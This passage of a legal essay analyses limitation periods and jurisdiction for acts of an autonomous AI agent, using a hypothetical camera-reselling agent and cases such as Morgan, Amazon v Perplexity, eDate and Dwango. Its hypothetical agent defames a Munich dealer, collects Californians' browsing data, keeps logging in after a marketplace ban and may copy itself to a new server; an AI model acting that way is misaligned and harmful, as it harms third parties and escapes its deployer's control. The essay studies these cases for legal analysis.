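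The Court treated his claim of a hostile work environment differently. This kind of harassment consists of repeated conduct, and a single insult may not be enough to sue over. All the incidents together make up one unlawful practice, so if one of them falls within the 300 days, the claim can cover the rest. The Court said that harassment on days 1 to 100 and again on day 401 could still be one claim. The last incident would not be part of the same claim if it had nothing to do with the earlier ones, or if the employer had taken action in between that ended the first episode.

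This is the most useful test for an AI agent because it depends on the legal wrong rather than the software. A buyer can sue over one broken camera without mentioning the other 899 sales, so each sale is separate. Under *Morgan*, being related is not enough to make the sales one act, even though the same program made them all with the same goal and memory.

Other things an agent does may be unlawful only in bulk. One automated visit to a website may cause no measurable loss, but 50,000 visits could mean a large bill for servers and staff. The provision Amazon used in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking statute, requires a private claimant to show losses of at least $5,000 over a one-year period, and smaller losses can be added together to reach that total. This statutory rule for grouping acts is far better than leaving a judge to decide whether a run feels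 like one thing.

### An accusation that stays online

Defamation law has answered this question in two ways. The older rule treats each publication as a separate wrong. In *Duke of Brunswick v Harmer*, an English case of 1849, the duke sent a servant to buy a copy of a newspaper issue that had libelled him about 17 years earlier. The time limit had long passed, but the court treated the sale of that copy as a new publication with a new limitation period. On the internet, this rule creates a new wrong each time somebody opens the defamatory page.

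Most American states, including California, replaced this with the single-publication rule. One edition of a newspaper counts as one publication, and the time limit for suing starts when it first comes out, however many people read it later. American courts have extended the rule to websites. England adopted a version in the Defamation Act 2013. There, the time limit runs from the first publication to the public, unless the same publisher later repeats the statement in a materially different manner.

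The single-publication rule treats the January accusation as a finished act with lasting effects, while the older rule treats it as a series of new acts. Neither rule makes it one continuing act, though it may feel like one to the dealer. The older rule also increases the number of places where the wrong occurs, because readers can be anywhere.

Most of the time, the single-publication rule seems fairer to publishers without being very unfair to victims, who can search for their own names. An agent complicates this because it may repeat a claim. If the camera agent stores "this dealer is a fraud" in its notes, it might include the claim in messages to buyers months later, where no search engine will find it. Those messages would be new statements to new people, and the single-publication rule should not protect them just because the wording is the same. But the dealer would need to know about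 them, which is another reason to ask for the agent's memory as well as its public posts.

### Three descriptions of the same run

The company's lawyers would probably like to describe the launch as the only human act. Ana's company made one decision, on 1 September 2025, and nobody there chose a buyer or wrote any of the accusation afterwards. Gervais and Nay read American statutes on electronic contracts as also focusing on the decision to deploy, which gives this description some support. It is also appealing because it involves only one date and one place, Lisbon, and nobody would need to examine millions of lines of logs.

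But Toussie's offence was complete when he failed to register, whereas the company did nothing unlawful when it started an agent to resell cameras on 1 September 2025. If a one-year limit ran from the launch, a buyer who received a broken camera in October 2026 would have run out of time before buying it. The launch does matter if the complaint is that the company set up the agent carelessly, for example without a rule against accusing other dealers. Even then, the time limit for a negligence claim commonly starts only when somebody has suffered damage.

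Claimants will often prefer to argue that each of the agent's actions is a new act by the deployer. This follows from the Hamm ruling, because if a chatbot's answers are the company's own conduct, each new answer is new conduct. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about an AI shopping assistant, holding that the user enters the website and the assistant is a tool. These acts are also easy to date, because software usually records the time of each action to the second.

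It is hard to decide what counts as an action. An agent might call its AI model 40 times to sell one camera, but nobody would say that the company had acted 40 times. Counting legal wrongs instead of software steps solves most of this problem, but not for wrongs that arise only when many acts are taken together. Treating each sale as a new act by the company also becomes harder to defend after Ana dissolves it in May 2026, because a company that no longer exists would be making new sales every week.

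The third possibility is that the deployer commits a continuing failure to stop the agent. This comes closest to the choice people make about a long run. After the launch, Ana did not decide on individual sales, but she could have switched the agent off on any day until she left. This description also covers neglect, which the other two tend to miss. Similarly, under Article 14, a state's breach of a duty to prevent an event begins when the event occurs and lasts as long as the event continues.

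Yet that rule presupposes a duty to prevent something, and Ana's company may not have had one. Similarly, under the United Nations commentary on the duty of states to end wrongful conduct, the question of cessation arises only once there has been a breach. A company that runs an agent lawfully has committed no breach, so it has nothing to cease. The rule could also turn every old wrong into a continuing one. Someone who broke a window in 2015 has failed to repair it every day since, and time limits would mean very little if courts treated that failure as a continuing wrong. Toussie's offence was not a continuing one, even though a regulation stated that his duty continued. A deployer who has lost the password may also be unable to stop the agent, although giving up the means of control could have been careless. Whether a deployer who has left still owes a duty to stop the agent is a separate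 problem.

A court does not need to pick one description for the whole run. Treating each legal wrong as a new act is the best starting point, because it fits both attribution and *Morgan*. Failing to stop should count as a separate wrong only where a rule requires the deployer to stop, such as a court order or a statute that forbids keeping certain data. The analogy with possessing contraband is fairly strong for such a statute, because the deployer would be breaking it for as long as it held the data, even if it had collected nothing new for months.

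### Updates, payments and bans

Some events can divide a run into parts. *Morgan* allows for this when it mentions an employer's intervening action, and the same idea applies to a deployer who steps in. If Ana's company had read the accusation in February 2026 and told the agent to stop discussing other dealers, a new accusation in June would look like a separate episode. If it had instead told the agent to be more aggressive with competitors, that instruction would be a separate human decision, and claims about careless instructions could start from that date.

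Most updates are less dramatic. A developer may replace the AI model behind an agent overnight without asking the deployer. If the new model behaves worse, the change could be relevant to a claim against the developer, but it is hard to see it as a new decision by Ana's company. It also should not restart the limitation period for the January post. American courts applying the single-publication rule to websites have held that adding unrelated material elsewhere on the site does not republish an old statement, and a security patch to the agent is even less related to the statement.

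Payments are an even weaker dividing line. Someone who renews a server rental by hand each month has a regular opportunity to reconsider, and the receipts are good evidence that the person knew the agent was running. An automatic charge to a forgotten credit card is very weak evidence of that. Renting a server is also lawful, so a renewal does not make the next month a new wrong. Ana's company paid in advance, so it did not have even a monthly renewal to prompt it to reconsider.

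A written ban matters much more because it can make unlawful what was lawful the day before. The leading American example is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. The Ninth Circuit held it liable under the CFAA for continuing after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court thus split the campaign into two periods, one before the letter and one after.

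Amazon tried to do the same to Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. This is the lawsuit that Baker McKenzie described. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon alleged that the tool did not stop after several cease-and-desist notices.

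On 9 March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The appeals court halted the order on 16 March (Digital Commerce 360, 2026), and the injunction never took effect (Ballard Spahr). The Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August and rejected another bid by Amazon on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

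Amazon's warnings did not help it under the CFAA because they went to Perplexity rather than the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon with the assistant's help and that Perplexity does not. They therefore did not need to decide how the warnings would have affected a company that did access the site. They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or under the CFAA if it exercised more control over the assistant.

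The English marketplace is in a better position than Amazon was because the camera agent it banned had no user apart from the company that deployed it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises businesses to ask who ultimately controls the tool and whether their own servers communicate directly with the other website. Ana's company set the goal, and the agent logs in from the server the company rents, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the company is probably the one accessing the marketplace. An English court would apply its own rules and might decide differently, but the ban would be hard to ignore if the court held the company to a notice that only the agent may have read.

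The ban still would not make everything after March 2026 one continuing act, because each login is a new entry. The logins resemble a series of trespasses more than a sailor's continued stay in the country. The comparison with the sailor would be closer if the agent had logged in once and kept the session open for weeks.

### The camera agent's deadlines

The dates below illustrate the effect using time limits of one year and three years, both running from the act. The dates assume that the agent kept selling, collecting data and logging in until the server stopped on 31 October 2026.

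| Event and way of counting | Clock starts | One-year limit ends | Three-year limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch as the only act | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2028 |
| Each sale as a separate act | Date of the sale, September 2025 to October 2026 | September 2026 to October 2027 | September 2028 to October 2029 |
| Each collection of browsing data as a separate act | November 2025 to October 2026 | November 2026 to October 2027 | November 2028 to October 2029 |
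| Data collection as one continuing act | 31 October 2026 | 31 October 2027 | 31 October 2029 |
| Accusation under the single-publication rule | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| Accusation under the older rule | Each time someone reads it | One year after each reading | Three years after each reading |
| Each login after the ban | March to October 2026 | March to October 2027 | March to October 2029 |

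Suppose everyone sues on 1 February 2027 and the limit is one year. If the launch were the only act, every claim would be too late. If each wrong counts separately, only buyers from before February 2026 are too late. The marketplace can sue over every login since the ban. The Californian visitors can't sue over the first three months of data collection unless all the collection was one continuing act. Under the single-publication rule, the dealer has missed the deadline by a few weeks at most, but under the older rule the dealer can still sue over any reading of the post in the past year. With a three-year limit, the results would be the same for claims filed on 1 February 2029.

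Under the older rule, the dealer's claim also does not depend on whether the agent is still running. The post is on somebody else's website, so people can still read it after the server in Virginia has stopped, and each reading would start a new limitation period.

The dissolution in May 2026 could bring some dates forward. If the wrong is the company's continuing failure to stop the agent, it arguably ended when the company did, because a company that no longer exists cannot fail to do anything. A one-year limit would then expire in May 2027 instead of October. A court would have good reason to resist this argument, because it would reward the company for dissolving while its agent carried on.

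Real deadlines are more complicated than these. Some start only when the victim learns of the wrong. Germany's ordinary three-year period generally begins at the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant knew the essential facts, so a dealer who saw the accusation in January 2026 might have until the end of 2029. Courts can sometimes extend a deadline. In the United States, a defendant can sometimes defeat a claim made before the deadline because the claimant waited unreasonably long. The applicable law determines which country's deadline applies.

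A careful lawyer would therefore list each wrong with its date and argue for a continuing act only as a fallback. The dealer's safest course is to assume the strictest count applies and sue before January 2027.

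## Deciding where each act took place

The lawyer also has to decide where each wrong on the list took place. An AI agent's act could be located in at least five places: where somebody gave the instruction, where the server is, where the message or intrusion arrives, where the victim suffers the loss, and where somebody controls the agent and benefits from it. For the accusation against the Munich dealer, the instruction to trade came from Lisbon and the server was in Virginia. People could read the post almost anywhere. The dealer lost business mainly in Germany, and any advantage over a competitor went to a company in Lisbon.

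The Law Commission's *Digital assets and (electronic) trade documents in private international law* (2025), a consultation paper by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that the English rules grew out of simple 19th-century cases. The victim, the wrongdoer, the damaged object, the unlawful act and the damage were usually all in one place, so it hardly mattered which of them a court looked at. With an AI agent, these are usually in different places, and which place the law uses depends on the type of act.

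### The place of the event and the place of the damage

EU law lets a victim choose between two places to sue. In *Bier v Mines de Potasse d'Alsace* (1976), a French mining company discharged chloride into the Rhine, and the polluted water damaged seedlings at a Dutch nursery. The jurisdiction rule referred to "the place where the harmful event occurred". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this covers both the place of the event that caused the damage and the place where the damage occurred. The rule is now Article 7(2) of Brussels Ia, the EU's current general regulation on jurisdiction. It applies when a defendant from one member state faces a lawsuit in another, so it covered Ana's company while the company existed in Lisbon.

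Only the initial damage counts, and the CJEU repeated in *Stichting Right to Consumer Justice and Stichting App Stores Claims v Apple* (2025) that the rule does not cover every place where people feel the later consequences. Suppose the Munich dealer loses customers and cancels an order with a supplier in Lyon. The supplier's loss follows from damage that had already occurred in Germany, so it does not give French courts jurisdiction.

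The place of the event is harder to determine for online acts, and the CJEU has chosen the defendant's seat over the server's location. In *Wintersteiger* (2012), a German company used an Austrian firm's trade mark as a keyword for search advertising. The court located the event at the advertiser's place of establishment, because a server's location is too uncertain to be foreseeable. In *Hejduk* (2015), a German company put an Austrian photographer's pictures on its website. The court again located the event at the company's seat, where the company had made and carried out the decision to publish them.

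By that reasoning, the accusation against the dealer began in Lisbon. Ana's company could object that the agent chose the words while running in Virginia. But if the post counts as the company's own conduct, accepting that objection would in effect make the answer depend on the server's location again, which would defeat the purpose of *Wintersteiger*.

The starting point for a claim against the developer is *Kainz* (2014), in which the CJEU held that the event giving rise to the damage from a defective bicycle occurred where the bicycle was made. That rule is hard to apply to an AI model with no single place of training. A court would probably look for the place where the developer made the relevant design decisions, often its head office, though *Kainz* does not require it to.

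### Sales and the place of business

The Law Commission's *Digital assets and ETDs in private international law* (2024), an earlier call for evidence, lists the place where the parties concluded a contract and the place of performance as common connecting factors. When an agent sells a camera, the place of performance is fairly easy to identify, because the parcel has a delivery address. The place where the contract was concluded is much harder to identify. English law has held since *Entores v Miles Far East* (1955), a case about telex messages, that an instantaneous acceptance takes effect where the other party receives it. If a German buyer accepts the camera agent's offer by clicking a button, a literal reading of that rule could put the contract in Virginia because a machine there received the click, even though neither party had any reason to think about Virginia.

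Under Article 10 of the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005), a message counts as sent from the sender's place of business and received at the recipient's, wherever the computers are. Article 6 adds that a location is not a place of business merely because the equipment is there or because other people can reach the system from there. An email address or domain name ending in ".de" also does not create a presumption that the business is in Germany.

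The convention presumes that a party's place of business is where that party has indicated. Only another party can rebut this, by showing that the first has no place of business there, which seems a fair way to divide the risk. If the camera agent had written "Berlin" in its seller profile, a business buyer could show that the company had no office in Berlin, but the company could not use its own agent's mistake to rebut the presumption.

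The convention binds only the fairly few states that have joined it, and it excludes purchases for personal, family or household use. It directly covers few of the camera agent's sales, but it shows how its drafters thought about servers. Section 15 of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a similar rule without the consumer exclusion. Unless the parties agree otherwise, electronic records count as sent from and received at their places of business. If a party has several, the place most closely related to the transaction counts. The reason given in the official comment is that the computer system's location may have nothing to do with the transaction.

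Both texts are hard to apply to an absent deployer. When there is no place of business, they use the person's residence, which works for a hobbyist selling from home. A dissolved company has neither a place of business nor a residence. For a sale in September 2026, a lawyer could reasonably point to the company's last address in Lisbon, but neither text provides for that.

### Defamation and the place of reputation

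In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia held that defamation by an online article ordinarily occurs where a reader downloads it, provided the victim has a reputation there, because a defamatory statement does its damage when somebody reads and understands it. Dow Jones, an American publisher, had put a magazine article about Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, on a subscription website. It argued that publication happened in New Jersey, where its servers were, when it uploaded the article. The ruling allowed Gutnick to sue in Victoria, and he limited his claim to the harm to his reputation there.

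Dow Jones warned that publishers would have to consider the law of every country from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe. The judges found this unrealistic, since a publisher that knows whom it is writing about can normally work out where that person's reputation is. Their reasoning is less reassuring for a company that deploys an agent. Ana's company did not know that its agent was writing about anyone, but the agent had information that its subject was a dealer in Munich. A court that attributes the post to the company could reasonably attribute that information to it too.

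EU law has developed a more detailed scheme, which divides courts by how much damage they may award:

| Court | Damage it may award | Can it order removal or correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the publisher is established | All of it | Yes |
| Where the victim has its centre of interests | All of it | Yes |
| Any other member state where people can access the content | Only the damage in that state | No |

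The option of suing at the victim's centre of interests comes from *eDate* (2011). The CJEU had previously let victims of newspaper libel sue for all their damage in the publisher's home country, or for the local damage in each country where the paper circulated. It added the centre of interests because online content can spread everywhere at once and do more harm. A person's centre of interests is usually their habitual residence.

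*Bolagsupplysningen* (2017) gave companies the option of suing for all their damage in the country where they have their centre of interests. A Swedish trade federation had put an Estonian company on an online blacklist for allegedly deceiving customers. The court held that a company's centre of interests is where it carries on the main part of its business, even if its registered office is elsewhere. It also held that a request to remove or correct online content is indivisible, because nobody can take down a web page for one country alone. Only a court that can award compensation for all the damage may therefore order the removal or correction.

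In *Gtflix* (2021), a Czech company sued a Hungarian film director in France over disparaging remarks on websites. The CJEU held that the French court could award damages for harm in France, even though it could not order the remarks removed. The ruling kept these local claims for online publications, which Advocate General Bobek had proposed abolishing in *Bolagsupplysningen* because they multiply the courts that can hear one dispute. A small company whose agent writes something disparaging may therefore face several lawsuits over a single post, though few victims will pay for a separate case in every country.

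If the dealer does most of its business in Germany, a court in Munich can award compensation for all the damage and order removal, and so can a court in Lisbon. A court in Vienna could compensate only the harm in Austria. This changes if the dealer sells mainly to Austrian customers online, because its centre of interests might then be in Austria. If the evidence does not show where the dealer does most of its business, the dealer can recover all its damage only in the publisher's home state.

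The content must also identify the victim. In *Mittelbayerischer Verlag* (2021), a Polish survivor of Auschwitz could not sue a German newspaper at his own centre of interests over the phrase "Polish extermination camp", because the article did not identify him individually. In *Idziski* (June 2026), which concerned a German broadcaster's portrayal of a Polish wartime military unit, the CJEU essentially confirmed its earlier rulings and read *eDate* restrictively, according to the blog Conflict of Laws. If the camera agent had written that "Munich dealers are frauds" without naming anyone, the dealer might be unable to rely on *eDate*.

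### Intrusions and data collection

Places of business matter less when an agent enters a system or takes information from it. In *Ashton Investments v Rusal* (2006), someone using an internet address registered in Russia allegedly read confidential documents on a server in London. According to the Law Commission, the English court treated the information as located where the server was. The location of the victim's server therefore mattered, although courts have often dismissed the location of the wrongdoer's server as incidental.

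The difference makes sense when a business keeps its own server in its own office. It is less convincing if the English marketplace rents server space in Ireland, or if its provider splits a database across several countries. The Law Commission suggests that a court could then consider where the cloud provider that controls the data is based. The marketplace's own place of business seems a better choice, because it issued the ban there and its staff deal with the unwanted logins there, while the provider may be an American company with no interest in the dispute.

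Under the Ninth Circuit's approach in the Amazon case, the camera agent's logins began at its server in Virginia and arrived wherever the marketplace's system received them. The server's location is therefore somewhat relevant, but it does not make Virginia the best place to decide whether an English ban was valid.

The browsing data raises the same problem in reverse, because the agent collected it from people in California and stored it in Virginia. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage's staff in Georgia recorded telephone calls with clients in California without telling them. The California Supreme Court still applied California's rule that everyone on a confidential call must consent to recording. A visitor whose device was in California when the agent collected the data has a similar argument, but the argument is weaker for a Californian who was browsing from a hotel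 in Paris.

### Purely financial loss

It is hard to decide where a financial loss occurred when the victim lives in one country and loses money from an account in another. In *Wunner*, a man living in Austria lost money gambling on the website of Titanium Brace Marketing, a Maltese company with no Austrian licence. The company was in liquidation, so he sued its two directors personally. They argued that everything relevant had happened in Malta, where the law did not make directors liable to a company's creditors.

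According to *Online games of chance*, the CJEU's press release of 15 January 2026 on the judgment, the damage occurred where the player habitually lived. Austrian law protected him by banning unlicensed gambling, and he suffered the loss when he played from Austria. The court said that online games are difficult to place physically and treated them as taking place where the player lived. It did not matter that he had transferred his stake to a Maltese bank account before losing it.

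An earlier case, *Kronhofer* (2004), placed an investor's loss where his investment account was, not where he lived. According to Mondaq, Advocate General Emiliou thought that reasoning suited people who had agreed to have assets managed abroad, but not consumers who gambled online. The two cases leave much room for argument about other losses. If an agent tricks a German into sending money to a false seller in Portugal, a lawyer could compare the victim to the gambler or to the investor.

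*Wunner* concerned Rome II, the EU regulation on the law applicable to torts, which normally applies the law of the place where the damage occurred. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo notes that Brussels Ia also allows a claim to be brought where the event that caused the damage took place, so a lawyer should be careful about using *Wunner* to choose a court. The case is still a worrying precedent for Ana, because it shows that the damage in an action against the people behind a failed company can be located in the customer's country.

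In the Apple App Store case, two Dutch foundations alleged that Apple charged developers an excessive commission of up to 30% and that users paid for it through higher prices. Apple argued that a court in Amsterdam had jurisdiction only over purchases made in Amsterdam. Dividing the case by residence would have split it among 11 Dutch court districts.

The CJEU (December 2025) observed that the Dutch version of the App Store was designed for the Netherlands, used Dutch and served people whose accounts were linked to that country. It treated this store as a "virtual space" corresponding to the whole of the Netherlands. The damage could therefore occur in the Netherlands even if a user bought an app while travelling, and any Dutch court competent for such collective actions could hear the whole claim.

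The ruling depends on competition law and on a collective action for unidentified users, so it will not determine where every online purchase took place, but its reasoning is useful for agents. If the camera agent had built a German-language shop with German delivery terms, a court could treat the shop as located in Germany, wherever the software ran. A single English-language listing open to buyers worldwide would be much harder to assign to one country.

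### Systems spread over several countries

An agent may carry out a single act through steps in several countries. Patent courts have had to decide where systems spread across countries operate, because a patent normally applies only in the country that granted it.

In *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005), the American company NTP sued the maker of BlackBerry phones over a system for sending emails to mobile devices. The system's relay, an essential part, was in Canada. The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents, held that customers used the system where they controlled it as a whole and benefited from it. Customers who sent and received messages in the United States therefore used it there, despite the Canadian relay.

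The judges reached a different result for NTP's method patents, which protected a series of steps rather than a physical system. A method is used within the United States only if every step takes place there, so the Canadian relay prevented infringement. This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents because almost everything they do can be described as either a system operating or a series of steps. If an agent's act is treated as a series of steps, moving one step abroad could mean that the act took place in no country.

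In two judgments on 3 March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court refused to let a company avoid Japanese patent law by using servers abroad. The Japanese company Dwango held patents for displaying viewers' comments across a video. FC2, an American company, offered a similar service to people in Japan from foreign servers. In one judgment, summarised in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking injunction against patent infringement, etc* (2025), the court held that sending the program from a server in the United States to users' devices in Japan counted as providing it under Japanese patent law. The other judgment concerned the creation of a system that included a foreign server.

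According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan*, the test is whether the patent, taking everything as a whole, was in substance implemented in Japan. JD Supra reports that Japan's specialist intellectual property court had earlier considered how the defendant acted, what the invention's parts in Japan did and where people could benefit from it. The Japan Times (2025) quotes Justice Kusano as finding "no special meaning" in the location of FC2's server, because the internet makes distribution across borders easy.

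Control and benefit are attractive tests because they focus on people. While Ana's company existed, both pointed mainly to Lisbon, although buyers received their cameras elsewhere. After May 2026, however, there may be nobody exercising control. If Ana kept the passwords in Brazil, a claimant could argue that control moved there with her. If she lost them, the host in Virginia was perhaps the only company able to switch off the agent, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the host was running a camera business.

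### Events that seem to be everywhere or nowhere

The Law Commission's consultation paper starts from the premise that the law can connect a thing to a country even if the thing has no physical location. Courts have long treated a debt, for example, as located where the debtor lives. A PDF on a laptop can count as being where the laptop is. If five laptops in different countries hold copies, a court might look at where most of the copies are or which laptop first held the file. A file in the cloud can count as being where the provider is.

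These methods fail when no copy and no person has a special role. Every full participant in the Bitcoin network, for example, stores an equally authoritative copy of its ledger. The Law Commission, borrowing a phrase from the scholar Amy Held, says such things exist "nowhere and everywhere at the same time". The scholar Matthias Lehmann calls them omniterritorial because they have equally valid links to countries all over the world.

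*Law Commission's Consultation Paper on Digital Assets/ETDs and PIL* (European Association of Private International Law, 2025) sets out the sequence of tests the Commission proposes for locating a loss. If the wrong interfered with an object that has a location, such as a device holding a password, the court should locate the loss where the object was. Otherwise, it should normally use the victim's physical location at the time. If the victim lost access to an online account usable from anywhere, and nothing favours one place over another, they should sue in the defendant's home court where possible.

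In its consultation questions, the Law Commission (2025) suggested a more radical approach to the applicable law. In truly decentralised cases, courts would stop looking for one country's law and aim for a just outcome by other means. They might consider the parties' expectations and the rules written into the software. According to the EAPIL post, English judges would probably not do this without a statute, because existing legislation sets out how to choose a law. Judges have also chosen a country's law in cryptocurrency cases. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* reports that a London court applied Chinese law to the question of whether fraud victims were owed a share of seized coins.

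The Law Commission's project page, *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law*, gave 2026 as the date for a final report. The Commission was still preparing that report in June 2026, and there has been no sign of publication since, so these proposals have no legal force.

They would be the wrong starting point for the camera agent, because one company launched it, one host ran it, and the payments went into somebody's account. An agent that paid for scattered computers with cryptocurrency and had no identifiable deployer would come closer to being everywhere. Even then, the dealer named in the accusation would be in Munich, and a parcel would have an address.

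### When the agent moves itself

If the camera agent had permission to rent computing power and copied itself to a cheaper server in Singapore in August 2026, very little would change for most claims. A buyer's parcel would still arrive in Germany, and the dealer's reputation would still be in Munich. The move also wouldn't affect contract rules based on the place of business.

When location matters, the Law Commission distinguishes claims about wrongful acts from claims about property. For a wrongful act, the relevant location is the one at the time of the act, so logins before August would still have begun in Virginia. For property, it is the place where somebody can effectively deal with the property when the case begins. If the marketplace wanted a stolen database returned, it would have to find out where the database was now or who controlled it. Otherwise it might win an order in a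 place where nobody could carry it out.

If the old server kept running, two copies of the agent might work on the same sales with the same accounts. A claimant would then need to show which copy sent a message, but only if the sender's location mattered. The Commission's suggestions for files on several laptops are little help, because the first copy or most of the copies may have done nothing wrong.

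The server's location has so little weight in deciding where the wrong occurred that a deployer's liability would usually be the same even if it could fairly say that it never chose Singapore. Deliberately moving the server would not reliably avoid liability either. Jones Day (2025) concludes from the *Dwango* rulings that companies now have less chance of avoiding Japanese patents by moving part of a system abroad.

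Blocking users in a country may do more to keep a service outside that country's law than moving the computer that runs it. According to Conflict of Laws, the CJEU accepted state-of-the-art geo-blocking, which refuses visitors from chosen countries, as an effective way to keep a website outside another member state's copyright law in its 2026 *Anne Frank* ruling. The author, Graham Smith, says this differs from the approach of British courts, which ask whether the website targeted the country. A deployer worried about Californian privacy law could therefore tell its agent not to collect data from visitors there, though how well this works depends on how reliably the agent can recognise them.

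### Records that prove location

Different records show where each act took place. The host's contract and billing data should show which data centre ran the agent and when. The marketplace's logs show when a login arrived and from which IP address. Delivery labels are better evidence of where buyers are than either of these sources. The best evidence of where the instruction was given is the company's own account history, together with its entry in the Portuguese commercial register.

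An internet address does not always show where a person or machine is. The Russian address in *Ashton* identified where somebody had registered the connection. An agent can also send its traffic through a relay in another country, sometimes because a website blocks data centres. Payment details are a useful check on location. In *Gutnick*, about 1,700 subscribers to the website had paid with Australian credit cards, which was good evidence that it had readers in Australia. The Apple case likewise relied on the country associated with a user's account.

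The agent's own notes are weaker evidence. A model may write that it contacted "a Canadian buyer" only because the buyer mentioned Toronto, or mistake its server's time for local time. A claimant should compare the notes with records from the host and the receiving website, which neither the agent nor Ana could easily have altered.

A claimant who finds the right host may still need proof from records held in another country. In the *Microsoft Ireland* case, American authorities wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and the company argued that exporting them would breach EU data protection law.

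### The camera agent's acts and places

The table shows how much weight each candidate place is likely to carry. The last column assumes that Ana's company still exists.

| Act | Instruction: Lisbon | Server: Virginia | Place of arrival | Place of loss | Control and benefit: Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sales | Strong, as the seller's place of business | Little or none | Strong: the delivery address | Some: the buyer's country | Supports Lisbon |
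| Accusation | Strong, as the place of the event | Little or none | Limited: wherever people read it | Strong: Germany | Little |
| Data collection | Some | Some, as the place of storage | Strong: California | Strong: California | Some |
| Logins after the ban | Some | Some, as the point of departure | Strong: the marketplace's system or business in England | Strong: England | Some |

The columns that list Lisbon are weaker evidence of where a sale took place once the company has gone. When a customer in Ontario buys a camera in September 2026, the original instruction still came from Lisbon, but no seller is doing business there. The delivery address in Ontario is then the most reliable location in the file.

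## Testing whether a court may hear the case

While Ana's company existed, the courts in Lisbon, where it was based, could hear almost any claim against it. But a buyer in California with a broken camera is unlikely to go to Portugal for a refund. To sue in California, the buyer needs a court there to have power over a company with no office, staff or property in the state.

The location of the harm is not always enough for a court to hear the case. American courts usually want evidence that the defendant did something to connect itself with the state, and EU courts want similar evidence when consumers sue a foreign seller in the consumers' own country. Canadian courts pay more attention to how closely the dispute relates to the province. The camera agent is hard to judge under the American and EU tests because Ana's company never named a country.

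### Contacts with an American state

The US Constitution limits a state court's power over people and companies from elsewhere. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has required "minimum contacts" between the defendant and the state. Ana's company has no home in the United States, so a state there can have only specific jurisdiction over it, which covers claims connected with what the defendant did in the state or directed at it. The Ninth Circuit's *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU* (2026) sets out the usual three steps:

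1. The defendant purposefully directed its activities at the state, or purposefully took advantage of the benefits of the state's laws.
2. The claim arises out of those activities or relates to them.
3. It is reasonable to make the defendant answer the claim there.

The two halves of the first step suit different cases. Purposeful direction means the defendant expressly aimed its acts at the state, knowing they would harm the claimant there. This test fits the camera agent's collection of browsing data. Taking advantage of a state's laws involves acting deliberately in the state or having continuing obligations to its residents, which fits the sales better.

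The idea of aiming comes from *Calder v. Jones* (1984). A writer and an editor in Florida worked on a *National Enquirer* article about the actress Shirley Jones, who lived in California. They compared themselves to a welder who works on a boiler in Florida and cannot control where it later explodes. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison and let her sue in California, because the pair had used California sources to write about her life there and knew that she would suffer most of the harm there.

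*Walden v. Fiore* (2014) limited this reasoning. A police officer at Atlanta airport seized about $97,000 in cash from two gamblers on their way to Las Vegas. They sued him in Nevada, where they were left without the money. The Court held unanimously that Nevada had no jurisdiction, because the officer had acted only in Georgia and the claimant cannot be the only link between the defendant and the state.

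For the second step, the leading case is *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Two Ford cars had crashed, one in Montana and one in Minnesota, but Ford had designed, built and first sold them elsewhere. It argued that its business in the two states had not caused the accidents. The Court decided that a claim can relate to a defendant's business in a state without a strict causal link, and Ford had advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states for years.

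Defendants rarely defeat jurisdiction at the reasonableness step, but one did in *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987). The injured Californian had settled, which left a Taiwanese company seeking money from a Japanese one. The Supreme Court found it unreasonable for a California court to hear that claim, partly because of the burden on a foreign defendant.

For a while, courts also used a special test for websites. In *Zippo Manufacturing v. Zippo Dot Com* (1997), the Pennsylvania company that makes Zippo lighters sued a Californian online news service with about 3,000 subscribers in Pennsylvania. A federal trial court put websites on a sliding scale. A state has jurisdiction if a company does business with its residents through the site, but not if the site only displays information. For anything in between, the answer depends on how interactive and commercial the site is. This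 was reasonable when many websites did little more than display information, but nearly every site is interactive now. The scale also helps little with an agent that emails people and lists goods on other companies' sites.

### Briskin and the end of singling out a state

Shopify provides the sales software behind many online shops. In 2019 Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought fitness clothing from a Californian shop that used it. He alleged that Shopify took his personal and financial data without consent and used it commercially, according to *Briskin v. Shopify Inc*, a summary by Public Citizen, which represented him on appeal. A trial judge and then three appeal judges found that California had no jurisdiction over Shopify. In April 2025 a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit disagreed.

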